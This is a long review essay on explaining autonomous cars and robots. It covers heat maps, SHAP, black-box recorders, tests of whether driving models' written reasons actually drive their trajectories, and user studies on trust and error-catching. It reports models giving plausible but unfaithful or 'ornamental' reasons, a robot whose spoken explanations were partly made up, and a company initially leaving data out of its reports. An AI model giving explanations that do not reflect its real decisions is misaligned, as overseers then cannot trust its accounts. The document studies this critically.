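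Perturbation-based methods cover part of the image, run the network again and measure how much the score changes. Suppose the score falls from 0.8 to 0.6 when the software covers the chain, and to 0.2 when it covers the posts. This means the car braked mainly because of the posts, so it might not brake for a chain hung between two trees. This method needs no access to the network's internal numbers, but checking 200 patches means running the network 200 more times. The covered image is also unlike the training data, so some of the change may be a reaction to the patch itself.

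The result also depends on what else is visible. Suppose the score is 0.1 with both the chain and the posts covered. Uncovering the chain adds 0.1 if the posts are still covered and 0.2 if they are visible. The Shapley value averages a part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be uncovered, which gives 0.15 for the chain and 0.55 for the posts. These add up to the full rise from 0.1 to 0.8. Ten parts have 1,024 combinations, so SHAP, the usual software for this, often approximates the values. Kuznietsov and colleagues warn that SHAP's explanations can be inconsistent with those of other methods.

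### Concepts, maps and simpler models

Engineers can also build the explanation into the network. A concept bottleneck model first scores concepts that people have named, such as "post" or "barrier", and then computes its decision from those scores alone. An engineer can change the barrier score by hand and see whether the car would still brake. The engineers must choose the concepts in advance and usually need training images labelled with them. If "chain" is not on the list, a chain can affect the decision only through the scores for other concepts.

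Other networks produce a readable intermediate output before the decision, such as a list of detected objects or an overhead map. In a traditional chain of programs, the planner receives only this output, so anything missing from it cannot have caused the braking. A merged system may also pass other information to its planner. Kuznietsov and colleagues therefore caution that intermediate outputs may be unreliable and cannot directly explain the system's decisions.

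A surrogate is a simple model that engineers fit to the decisions of a complex one. They might record a planner's choices in 100,000 situations and train a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to make the same choices. A related method, LIME, fits a simple model only to the complex model's decisions on small variations of one input. A tree that matches the planner in 99% of situations may still be wrong about every stop for a chain, because such stops are rare.

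### Written reasons

Some systems generate an explanation after making a decision. Kuznietsov and colleagues describe an early design in which a second network learned to write explanations from driving videos that people had annotated. To tie the text to the driving, the researchers aligned the two networks' attention maps, which show how strongly each network weighted different parts of the image. But a network trained this way still learns what people would say about a scene. Its explanations may therefore be what Kuznietsov and colleagues call justifications, which show why a decision was good without showing how the system reached it.

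Vision-language-action models can write their reason for an action before producing the action. In *GRAVA* (2026), a single model writes its reasoning and then a compact driving action, which the software converts into a trajectory by a fixed procedure. Each new symbol depends on the earlier ones, so the reasoning can influence the action, but this order doesn't guarantee that it will. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, warns that text may only look like reasoning if a separate planner produced the action. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) reports that the reasoning and the action are weakly coupled.

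Full sentences also take time to generate. *XCoT-VLA* (2026), from the carmaker XPeng, replaces them with two to six compact symbols so that the model can plan in real time, but people may need a translation to follow the reasoning.

### Records and explanations

A record contains what the robot sensed, detected and did, and when. An explanation gives the reason for an action. If a self-driving car's log contains the sentence "slowing because the road ahead is blocked", the entry proves that the software produced that sentence at that moment, but not that the car slowed for that reason.

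Ordinary cars already carry event data recorders. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) describes their main purpose as helping investigators understand a car's movement just before a crash, including its speed, braking and throttle position. US rules will increase the recording from five seconds at two samples a second to 20 seconds at ten samples a second, phased in from September 2028. Recorders will then store 200 samples instead of 10, but the data will still show only that the car braked, not why. A near miss normally leaves no record, because only a crash or a similar physical event triggers storage.

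Automated cars need more because, as SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) points out, the driving system may hold the only first-hand evidence of a collision. The *DSSAD guidance document* from UNECE, the UN body that writes vehicle rules, describes a recorder that logs when automated driving starts and stops, when the car leaves its operational design domain and when it falls back. The recorder also stores the car's movements and sensor information from around the time of a collision. According to TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, these data can show whether a car followed the correct procedure on its way to a minimal risk condition.

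Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots in 2017. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) predicted that storing the internal states of a robot's ethical reasoning in such a box would let investigators discover exactly why the robot had made a wrong decision. That is plausible for a robot that follows written rules, but storing the internal states of a deep network would not make them readable.

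Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the proposal into a draft standard. The box receives data from the robot but sends nothing back, so it cannot affect how the robot behaves. When its memory is full, it overwrites the oldest records. The draft has optional fields for motor commands, sensor readings, camera images and a "robot decision code and reason". It requires only bookkeeping items such as the robot's clock time. Each record ends with a checksum, a number computed from its contents that reveals accidental damage. The draft specifies a non-cryptographic checksum, so a person who altered the record could recompute it.

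### What investigators got from a black box

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of a black box in a staged accident. Volunteers acted out a warehouse scene in which a worker wearing powered arm supports scuffled with a colleague, who fell. The worker later collapsed while lifting a box alone. Two investigators who had not seen the scene interviewed the participants and examined the black box's log, which held 12 values per second.

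The investigators could not establish whether the worker had pushed the colleague. The log showed no movement of the powered arms at the time, but the muscle-sensor readings were missing because of a fault. For the later accident, every value dropped to zero, and the investigators concluded with high confidence that the device had lost power. They were right, because the organisers had disconnected it. But a broken recorder could have produced the same zeros, so Winfield and colleagues recommend a regular "heartbeat" entry to show that the robot is on and working.

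The investigators, one of them a professor who studies accidents, found the data hard to interpret and asked for a tool to plot or replay them. They also warned that a log can be persuasive and misleading because it records only part of what happened. This staged case shows that the answer can depend heavily on one missing sensor, but a single case is not enough to estimate how often a black box would settle a real dispute.

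An earlier paper, *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020), gives a fictional example in which the log does not contain the reason for a robot's failure. A home robot fails to raise the alarm after an elderly woman falls, and its log shows faulty sensor data and a lost connection. Investigators learn from the cleaner that she regularly wiped the robot with disinfectant, which had almost certainly damaged the sensors. They then build a graph of causes and test each proposed cause by asking whether the outcome would still have happened without it.

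### Storing the reason with the record

Some designs store explanations alongside the data. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) describes TRACE, a system that logs a robot's decisions from sensor reading to movement. In one simulated case, a warehouse robot stopped for a worker 1.5 metres away. The log gave the distance and an estimated collision risk of 0.70 as the reason. It also stored two counterfactuals, which state what would have changed the decision: the robot would have slowed down instead if the worker had been at least 2 metres away, and carried on if the risk had been below 0.2.

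An investigator could check such an account against the planner's rules. The account is less informative about perception, because TRACE can use a neural network to detect the worker. The log then contains the network's label without the reason for it.

Temel reports that 98.1% of 500 simulated decisions could be reconstructed. A decision counted as reconstructable if the log contained the action, the alternatives and a reason, so the test measured whether these fields were filled in, and nobody tried to reconstruct a decision from them. The simulation was set to cut short 2% of the reasons and lose 2.5% of the counterfactuals, so the score largely reflects those settings. Temel also reports 23 incomplete records, which would make the figure 95.4%. The scores for rival methods are Temel's estimates from their designs, not results from running them.

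Detailed logs also take up a lot of space. Temel expects a robot making ten decisions a second to produce 1.7 to 4.2 gigabytes of logs a day, and proposes keeping full detail for only 24 hours, except for flagged decisions. If a monitor missed a failure and nobody noticed the resulting near miss within a day, only a summary would remain.

### Four links in accountability

For a company or person to be held accountable for a robot's action, someone must be able to obtain an account of it, the account must be true, a competent person must be able to judge it, and consequences must be able to follow. An interpretability layer can help with some of this:

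| Link | What the layer could supply | What depends on institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can obtain the account | A stored explanation | A right of access and a common data format |
| The account is true | An explanation computed from what produced the action | Independent tests and secure custody |
| A competent person can judge it | A readable form | Trained investigators with enough time |
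| Consequences can follow | Evidence | Regulators, courts and companies that act on it |

Access to recorded data often depends on the manufacturer. Winfield and colleagues write that the family in the fictional home-robot case would be "totally reliant on the goodwill of the robot manufacturer". UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* recommends that recorded driving data be retrievable through an interface that meets a public standard. This would remove a technical obstacle, but outsiders would still need permission to use the interface. Cruise, for example, had data on the dragging but at first left it out of its written reports.

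To trust an account, people need to know that nobody has altered it and that it gives the real reason. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026), which concerns AI agents in general, compares a company's own log to a logbook written by an aircraft's crew. A flight recorder is more trustworthy because the manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator opens it. Similar protection for a robot's log would make tampering harder, but it would not show whether the explanations in the log are true.

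Consequences can mean a safer design or a penalty, and these aims can conflict. Winfield and colleagues note that aviation investigators keep their work separate from decisions about blame so that people will speak openly. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN working group took a similar position on recorders for automated driving, saying that their main purpose is to monitor safety and show when the system was in control, although the data may also be used to decide liability. An explanation could serve both aims, but engineers may be less willing to discuss its weaknesses if it could later be used against them in court.

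### The claims in the 2024 review

Kuznietsov and colleagues make the fullest case for explanations in driving. They searched three databases in September 2023 and selected 84 works, before most of the driving models that write out their reasons had appeared. They argue that explanations could help engineers find faults, help passengers judge how far to trust a car, and help regulators and insurers assess liability. They group the proposed uses into five:

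- Interpretable design makes the driving software itself understandable.
- Surrogate models approximate software that is not.
- Interpretable monitoring uses an understandable model to check the software's outputs while the car drives.
- Auxiliary explanations, such as heat maps and written reasons, accompany the software's normal output.
- Interpretable safety validation generates dangerous test scenarios in a form that engineers can understand.

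Monitoring and validation can improve safety most directly, because a program can act on an alarm and engineers can fix faults they find in testing. According to the review, both greatly improve safety, but it gives no accident or collision figures to support this. Auxiliary explanations are the largest group, with about 35 works. In the review's assessment, they usually don't improve safety or trustworthiness because they reveal too little about the decision.

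The review also defines a decision as traceable only if an outside auditor can follow its causes from input to output. By this definition, no system that relies on an opaque network is traceable, even with a heat map or a surrogate added. These additions therefore cannot support the part of the argument for accountability that depends on traceability. Kuznietsov and colleagues accept that these methods are not sufficient for regulation or the courts, and recommend combining several kinds of explanation and monitoring.

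The review's tables do not record which works tested a safety benefit, so these works cannot be counted from the review. The tables mark seven works as including a study with users, and the text mentions a human evaluation in one more. Some works tested something related to safety. One understandable traffic-sign classifier withstood deliberate attacks better than competing classifiers, and another team used heat maps to find a detector's false detections and improve its training. Neither result shows that a car had fewer accidents. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) expect explanations to have substantial safety benefits, but write in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that researchers have not rigorously explored them. A later survey, *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), nevertheless lists interpretability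 among the "clear advantages" of these models.

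## Do a robot's explanations reflect what drove its actions?

An explanation is plausible if it sounds right to the person reading it, and faithful if it reflects what produced the action. Suppose the car in the side road brakes because its network responds to the two posts, but its written reason is "slowing because a chain blocks the road". This explanation is plausible, since a careful driver might give the same reason, but it is unfaithful and could mislead an engineer about when the car will brake.

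*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods that score each part of an input, credits the distinction to Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, who argue that researchers often confuse the two. An explanation can omit something that influenced the action or include something that did not. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) sorts tests by which of these errors they detect. Reading the explanation alone cannot reveal either error, so researchers change the network, its input or the explanation itself and observe what else changes.

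### Testing heat maps

One simple way to check a heat map is to replace the network's trained weights with random numbers. This erases what the network learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change. Julius Adebayo and colleagues ran this check in 2018. Grad-CAM's maps changed, but those of some other methods, including guided backpropagation, hardly changed when the researchers randomised the network's later layers. The maps that hardly changed mostly traced the outlines of objects, much as a simple edge detector would, so they looked convincing whatever the network had learned. A map that passes the check can still highlight the wrong pixels.

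A stricter test covers parts of the image, as perturbation-based methods do, and checks the heat map's predictions against the result. A standard measure for this is infidelity:

infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

In the previous section's example, the braking score fell by 0.2 when the software covered the chain, by 0.6 when it covered the posts and by 0.7 when it covered both. The Shapley values predict falls of 0.15, 0.55 and 0.7, so the infidelity is about 0.002. Swapping the heat map's values for the chain and the posts would raise the infidelity to about 0.11.

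The infidelity score depends on what the researchers cover. If they had only ever covered the chain and the posts together, both maps would have had a perfect score of zero. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeats an older criticism that heat maps often help researchers build intuitions without making a claim that a test could refute. Measuring infidelity gives researchers a refutable claim, but only about the changes they try.

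### Editing the reasons of four driving models

Driving models that write their reasons allow a more direct test. Researchers can change the written reason, keep the camera images the same and check whether the trajectory changes.

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tests how closely reasoning is tied to action in four models: AutoVLA, ORION and two versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo. Alpamayo writes a one-sentence reason, such as "slow down for the red traffic light", and plans the next 6.4 seconds of driving. The older version, R1, learned from examples. The newer version, 1.5, was also trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and earns rewards. Part of the aim was to bring its actions into line with its reasons.

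The researchers deleted each model's text or replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length. They also changed only the decision, by rewriting it (for example, from "nudge left" to "nudge right"), by negating it with a fixed template, or by inserting a decision from another scene. Because a model may react to any change of wording, they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

effect = shift after the edit − shift after a paraphrase

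The shift is the average distance between matching points on the old and new trajectories. If rewriting the decision moves the trajectory by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3, the effect is 0.6 metres. The researchers then compared this with the shift after blanking the cameras, which was between 2.4 and 3.3 metres. The table gives each effect as a share of that shift:

| | Text deleted | Filler | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision from another scene |
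|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 19% | 17% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| ORION | 7% | 8% | −1% | 4% | 1% |
| Alpamayo R1 | 7% | 1% | 15% | 3% | 2% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0% | 3% | 19% | 18% | 14% |

For AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of text mattered more than its meaning. Changing the decision in ORION's text moved its trajectory no more than paraphrasing it did. AutoVLA showed the same pattern on a second set of scenes. Only Alpamayo 1.5 responded to all three changes of meaning.

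Manalu and colleagues describe the link between reasons and actions as weak because changing the meaning of the reasons had, at most, a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. But losing every camera is an extreme comparison. For Alpamayo 1.5, changing the meaning shifted the trajectory by 0.64 metres on average and 2.1 metres at its end. A sideways shift of that size could put a car partly into the next lane.

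The researchers also erased the objects that AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo versions had given as reasons, using software that fills in a realistic background. Across 425 erased objects, the new reasons no longer referred to the missing object, so the text did respond to the images. The trajectories did not always change with the reasons. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5 had planned to nudge right around a stopped truck. After the truck was erased, its new explanation was that it would nudge left for another vehicle, but its trajectory stayed almost the same. The researchers do not report how often this happened.

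### Conflicting results for Alpamayo 1.5

In a smaller experiment, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) replaced the reasons of four models in a scene where a car accelerates through a green light, and found no influence on the models' actions. The five substitutes called for caution because of a pedestrian, emergency braking for a red light, hard acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. The experiment is part of *CausalDriveBench*, which mainly tests whether models can answer questions about cause and effect in road scenes.

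With the camera images available, the five trajectories were nearly identical for both driving models, Alpamayo 1.5 and OpenREAD. When the researchers hid the images, OpenREAD's trajectories began to differ, but Alpamayo 1.5's stayed nearly identical, even without the record of its past movement. The two general-purpose models' trajectories broke down without images. Chembu and colleagues conclude that the driving models' reasoning is "ornamental", but limit this finding to the one scene.

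By contrast, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *VLADriveBench* that changing Alpamayo 1.5's stated reasons changed how it drove in a closed-loop simulator. To check that inserting text did not itself change the driving, they first reinserted the model's own words, and its predicted trajectory stayed exactly the same. They then inserted a reason that mentioned a car ahead when the road was empty. After 5.9 seconds, the simulated car had travelled 20.1 metres less than it did without the inserted reason. On another route, the model had got stuck in all four attempts after describing obstacles that were not there. When the researchers gave it a reason to accelerate, it finished the route every time.

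These effects may be larger than on real roads. Alpamayo learned from real driving, so the simulator's images were unfamiliar and may have influenced it less than usual. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the sizes of the effects as upper limits, but expect their direction to be the same on real roads.

The evidence that Alpamayo 1.5's reasons have some influence on its actions is stronger than the evidence that they have none. Manalu and colleagues found an influence across 349 real driving events, whereas the CausalDriveBench experiment, which found none, used one scene. Clear camera images can mask the influence of text, but this does not explain why the text had no effect even when the images were hidden. The two studies may have inserted their text in ways that affected the model differently.

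### Why a matching reason proves little

The paper that introduced *ORION* (2025) reports that the model predicts its trajectory "following the reasoning instruction" and calls the model's interpretability surprising. In the simulator, the model's actions matched its reasons between 74% and 100% of the time, depending on the situation and the distance to the hazard.

Nguyen and colleagues then took a reason that had made ORION brake and inserted it throughout a drive on an empty road. This shortened the distance the model planned to cover in three seconds by an average of 0.44 metres. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and only the word "depicts", repeated, shortened it by 0.85 metres, so the text's meaning did not account for its effect on the driving.

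A robot's stated reason can match its action without causing it, because both can come from the same camera image. Suppose one part of a network uses the image of the chain to brake, and another part uses the same image to write "the road is blocked". The sentence is true and fits the action, but the car would have braked without it. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* notes that some driving models generate their text and trajectory from shared visual features in this way. Erasing the chain from the image would change both the sentence and the braking, so that test cannot show whether the sentence caused the braking. To find out, researchers have to change the sentence while keeping the image fixed.

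Manalu and colleagues' results show that a model's trajectory can agree with its stated reason even when the reason has little influence on it. When AutoVLA's reason specified a move to the left or right, its trajectory ended on that side in 187 of 202 cases, even though changing the meaning of the text had little effect. Alpamayo 1.5 was more sensitive to meaning, but its trajectory ended on the stated side in only 71 of 155 cases, about as often as expected by chance.

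The second figure may exaggerate the mismatch, because a car that nudges left on a right-hand bend can still end up further to the right. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) checked 150 of Alpamayo 1.5's reasons by hand, with the road layout in view. They set aside 50 as unreliable, mostly because the scene did not support them. One of these concerned a "lead vehicle" that was really in the next lane. Of the remaining 100, 74 matched the trajectory. This result is not directly comparable with the earlier figure, because it covers all kinds of manoeuvre, including simple ones such as staying in lane.

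### Reasons can help without being faithful

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. Writing out a reason might improve the driving simply because the network does more computation before it plans.

In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested whether writing reasons improves the trajectories of Alpamayo R1, a model from their own company, NVIDIA. They ran it on 1,996 recorded scenes, both clean and with added noise, fog or changes in brightness. Its trajectories were on average 2.06 metres from the real ones when it wrote reasons and 2.33 metres when the researchers cut the text to a single symbol, an improvement of 11.8% with reasons. They note that cutting the text also reduces how much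 the model generates, so the gain may not come from the reasoning itself.

They also found that when the added noise or fog changed the written reason, the trajectory moved 5.3 times as far as when the reason stayed the same. The researchers describe this as a correlation. Bad images could disturb the text and the trajectory separately, so the result does not establish a close link between them. The text also gave no sign of uncertainty, and phrases such as "the lane ahead is clear" appeared with essentially the same confidence whether the images were clean or corrupted.

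In an earlier study, *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained models with and without written reasons and found only minor differences in planning. Removing information about the car's own movement and route made planning much worse. A model trained on that information alone, without images or reasons, did as well as one that had everything. The researchers suggest that the reasoning was a by-product of training. However, because they compared separately trained models, the study does not show whether a particular model used the reasons it wrote.

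Foutter and colleagues compared Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning on 200 samples. A person judged whether the two versions' reasons differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The later version often planned a more accurate trajectory even when its reasons were no better, and sometimes when they were worse, so better driving is weak evidence of better explanations.

A reason can also be useful as part of a safety monitor. Among the 100 reliable reasons that Yu and colleagues checked, the trajectory was unsafe in 7 of the 26 cases where it did not match the reason, compared with 2 of the 74 where it did. An alarm triggered by mismatches would have caught 7 of the 9 unsafe trajectories, whether or not the reasons had caused them. But 19 of its 26 alarms would have been false, and the researchers had first removed the unreliable reasons by hand, which a car could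 not do while driving.

### Training a model to be consistent

Foutter and colleagues argue that if models don't become consistent on their own, engineers can train them to be. Their planner, a separate model from Alpamayo, describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre, names the manoeuvre and then plans a trajectory. A second network, called Pinocchio, checks five links:

- whether the description fits the scene
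- whether the justification follows from the description
- whether the manoeuvre follows from the justification
- whether the trajectory carries out the manoeuvre
- whether the trajectory also fits the justification

The planner is rewarded for passing these checks as well as for accurate trajectories. Pinocchio was trained on labels from Google's Gemini. These labels agreed with the majority of four human annotators on 87% to 95% of examples, depending on the link.

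The researchers trained the planner on scenes from the United States and tested it on about 20,000 from Germany:

| What the training rewarded | All five links consistent | Average trajectory error |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate trajectories | 43.4% | 4.17 m |
| Reasons similar to the reference ones | 57.5% | 4.28 m |
| Consistency and accurate trajectories | 61.4% | 4.32 m |

Training for consistency raised the share of fully consistent outputs by 18 percentage points compared with training for accuracy, and by 4 points compared with the method that checked reasons against reference ones. Nearly four in ten outputs still contained an inconsistency. Trajectory error was also 3% to 4% higher than with training for accuracy across the German and American tests.

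The researchers tested unusual situations by adding hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 images. Their planner gave an appropriate reason and a matching response in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. They call this a 1.6-fold improvement, but it is about five scenes instead of three, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

Gemini supplied the labels for Pinocchio, added the hazards to the images and also judged these results, so some of the improvement may mean that the planner learned to produce what Gemini accepts. Foutter and colleagues also state that consistency is necessary for faithfulness, as they strictly define it, but does not prove it. A model can earn the reward by choosing an action that follows from its reason, or by writing a reason that fits an action it would have chosen anyway.

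Rewarding consistency may also narrow a model's reasoning. Alpamayo 1.5 answered 37% of the questions in *CausalDriveBench* correctly, compared with 71% for Cosmos-Reason-2, the general-purpose model that Chembu and colleagues treat as its starting point. They suspect that the reward for matching reasons to actions tied the model's reasoning too closely to ordinary driving. Their evidence comes from three models trained in different ways, and answers that the scoring software could not read counted as wrong.

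### What a failed edit test leaves open

A robot's stated reason may have contributed to its action even if editing that reason doesn't change the action. Suppose the image of a red light and the sentence "the light is red" would each be enough to make a car brake. Changing the sentence to "the light is green" would not stop the car from braking, because the image is enough. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their test can miss the influence of a stated reason in this way when the visual evidence is strong.

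An edited reason can also make the model's text contradict its camera images, which may never have happened in training. Ignoring the text may be the safer response. The researchers placed an obstacle in front of a simulated car driven by Alpamayo 1.5 and inserted the false reason that the road was clear. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. Without the false reason, it had stopped every time. Even with the false reason, it stopped for a parked car, which was easier to see. An edit test would rate the model as more faithful in the trials that ended in a collision, because its driving followed the inserted reason.

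Different tests can also give different results. Alpamayo R1 would pass a test that only rewrote its decisions, with an effect of 15%, but would come close to failing one that negated them or inserted decisions from other scenes. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) addresses this kind of conflict between measures. The evidence against ORION's reasons is stronger than a single failed test would provide, because two research groups using different edits and scenes both found that the meaning of those reasons had little effect.

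### Making the readable step the only route

Engineers could avoid much of this doubt by making the explanation the action's only source of information. Under Foutter and colleagues' strict definition, each step may depend only on the one before it, and the trajectory only on the named manoeuvre. If someone changed "keep lane" to "turn right", the car would have to turn right, whatever its cameras showed. None of the driving models in these tests works this way. For instance, Alpamayo's trajectory generator receives image features as well as the text.

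An explanation from a concept bottleneck model comes closer to reflecting what drove the decision, because the model has to base its decision on scores for named concepts. Lee and colleagues cite work on knee X-rays in which the model's predictions improved significantly when experts corrected these scores. But a list of concepts made for one task may not suit another.

A sentence leaves out too much detail for planning how to drive. "Slow down for the chain" doesn't include the distance to the chain, so a planner given only that instruction could not tell whether to brake gently or hard. An overhead map with the obstacle marked 30 metres ahead would show the distance, and people could still inspect it. A traditional pipeline of separate programs already works in much this way.

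The more strictly a car's actions depend on its written reason, the more an error in that reason matters. Of the 150 reasons from Alpamayo 1.5 that Yu and colleagues checked, 43 included something the scene did not support and 7 called for an unsafe manoeuvre. A car that could act only on its written reason could not use a direct view of the road to correct such errors. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, because the close link between reason and action makes the reason informative but also lets a false reason cause a crash.

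These studies do not measure how much worse a car would drive if it had to act only on a readable step. Training a planner for consistency increased its trajectory error by 3% to 4%, but the tests were open-loop and the planner could still use its images directly, so a strict bottleneck could impair driving more. Nguyen and colleagues suggest catching false reasons before they reach the trajectory generator, or limiting how far a reason can influence safety-critical actions. With such a limit, a false reason would be less likely to cause a crash, but the written reason would no longer fully account for what the car did.

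## Do explanations help people supervise robots or assign responsibility?

An explanation that accurately describes why a robot acted may still not help the person who receives it. A supervisor needs to notice when the robot is about to make a mistake, and an investigator needs to work out why it made one and who was responsible. Many user studies instead measure something easier, such as whether people liked the explanation.

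The table sorts sixteen studies in which people received explanations from a machine or saw how confident it was. Each study counts once, under the measure closest to safety or responsibility:

| Closest measure | Studies | Involving robots or automated vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Liking, trust, comfort or attention | 2 | 2 |
| Self-rated understanding | 2 | 2 |
| Catching errors, relying on advice or driving | 11 | 7 |
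| Assigning blame | 1 | 1 |

These sixteen studies are a selection, so the counts don't show how common each kind is. None of them involved people taking over from a real robot.

### Thirty people and a talking robot

Sotomi, Kodi and Arab (2025), in *Trust Through Transparency*, tested a small mobile robot that explained its navigation. One program wrote a caption for the robot's camera image and another made a heat map. A language model turned both into a sentence, which the robot spoke and displayed. Thirty students and faculty members watched the robot with and without explanations, both when a person steered it and when it drove itself, then filled in a questionnaire.

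After the runs in which the robot drove itself, 73% of participants said the explanations had helped them understand its decisions, 67% said their trust had increased, and 70% said they had felt more in control, although they were only watching. The researchers also computed a preference score that counts each neutral answer as half a vote for explanations. They report 76.7%, but their published counts of 22 people in favour and 6 neutral give (22 + 3)/30, or 83.3%.

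The explanations had little to do with how the robot chose its path. The language model received the caption and a summary of the heat map showing which parts of the image had influenced the caption. It did not receive the planned route, and it was instructed to end with "a random suitable rerouting phrase". The explanations took about 20 seconds on average to appear, and the runs that included them lasted only 22 or 23 seconds, so many must have come too late to be useful.

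The robot made slightly fewer sudden stops with explanations, 18 instead of 21 when it drove itself, but these are averages of only four runs. Participants did not have to predict the robot's next move or spot a mistake. The study therefore shows that people like a robot that explains what it is doing, even when the explanations are partly made up.

### Why more trust can mean less safety

Suppose a robot proposes 100 actions, of which 90 are right. Without explanations, a supervisor accepts 81 of the right actions and 4 of the 10 wrong ones. With explanations, the supervisor accepts 88 right actions and 8 wrong ones. The supervisor now trusts the robot more and decides correctly 90% of the time, up from 87%. But the robot also carries out twice as many wrong actions, which makes it more dangerous if those are the actions that injure people.

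Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. More trust alone does not produce appropriate reliance. In experiments with AI assistants, *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that over-reliance was highest among people with the most trust and under-reliance was highest among those with the least. Raising everyone's trust could therefore reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance.

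Explanations can also affect people's trust in a car when its driving stays the same. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman and Kirsh (2024) showed 232 people simulated drives in which the car drove identically but its explanations contained different numbers of errors. According to *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), average confidence in the car's driving fell from 5.16 with accurate explanations to 3.68 with some errors and 2.84 with more. Lower confidence would be sensible if the wrong explanations revealed a fault in the car's perception, but passengers can't know that unless the explanations are faithful. Good explanations may also make bad driving look better, though this experiment did not test that.

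In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), people watched videos of a robot moving objects and then bet either on its success or on a fair coin, losing $2 of their pay if they lost the bet. Judging by their bets, they considered the robot as reliable when a success immediately followed a failure as when it succeeded with no earlier failure. The study did not test explanations, but its result suggests that trust may depend more on a robot's latest attempt than on its record.

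### Accepting good advice and missing bad advice

Some of the most detailed evidence on catching errors comes from a simulated military task. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) asked 131 students to choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. Software recommended one and was right 75% of the time. On half the missions, it showed only how much weight it gave to travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. On the other half, it also showed its calculations, where an attentive student could find its mistakes. For instance, if the software had failed to account for rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol was missing from its chart.

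| | Weights only | Calculations shown |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 85% to 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |
| Trust, out of 5 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The fuller explanations made the students faster, more trusting and more accurate overall, but almost all of the gain in accuracy came from accepting correct advice. The students still accepted more than a quarter of the wrong advice, even though the evidence against it was on the screen.

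The students may not have read the explanations closely. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), people could ask for the calculations when they wanted them, which the researchers hoped would make them pay more attention. People asked for them on only 39% of missions in the first experiment (73 students) and 43% in the second (88 students). They asked more often when a mission looked difficult, but not when a mistake would cost them more money. Having the choice did not improve their decisions.

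The same paper pools six experiments with this task. On average, fuller explanations made people trust the software more, agree with it more and accept more of its correct advice, but did not make them reject more of its wrong advice. The experiments all come from one research group. The participants were novices, so trained operators might do better.

Tatasciore and colleagues cite two results that are less encouraging for robots that seldom fail. Gegoff and colleagues found that explanations helped people reject wrong advice from unreliable software, but not from reliable software. Bhaskara and colleagues found that explanations made people worse at rejecting wrong advice. Supervisors have little reason to study a robot's explanations when its past decisions have been consistently good.

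### When the form of the explanation matters

Explanations can help people catch errors if they make the errors easy to see. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025), 30 people directed a simulated self-driving car through a city. At each junction the car suggested a turn and explained its suggestion with a sentence, a highlighted image or a decision tree. About 30% of the suggestions were wrong. People accepted wrong suggestions less often with sentences than with highlighted images. Decision trees took longer to read, but people who used them were less likely to make several mistakes in a row.

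The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, planted a clue in each wrong one, such as a mention of the weather, and trained participants to spot these clues. A real robot's errors don't come with such clues. Every participant also got some form of explanation, so the study shows which form worked best but not whether any of them worked better than a suggestion with no explanation.

In a second experiment with 60 people, the software chose the form of explanation for each person. People accepted more wrong suggestions when it used only their stated preferences than when it also used how well they had done with each form. A preference score like the one for the talking robot is therefore a poor basis for choosing a supervisor's explanations.

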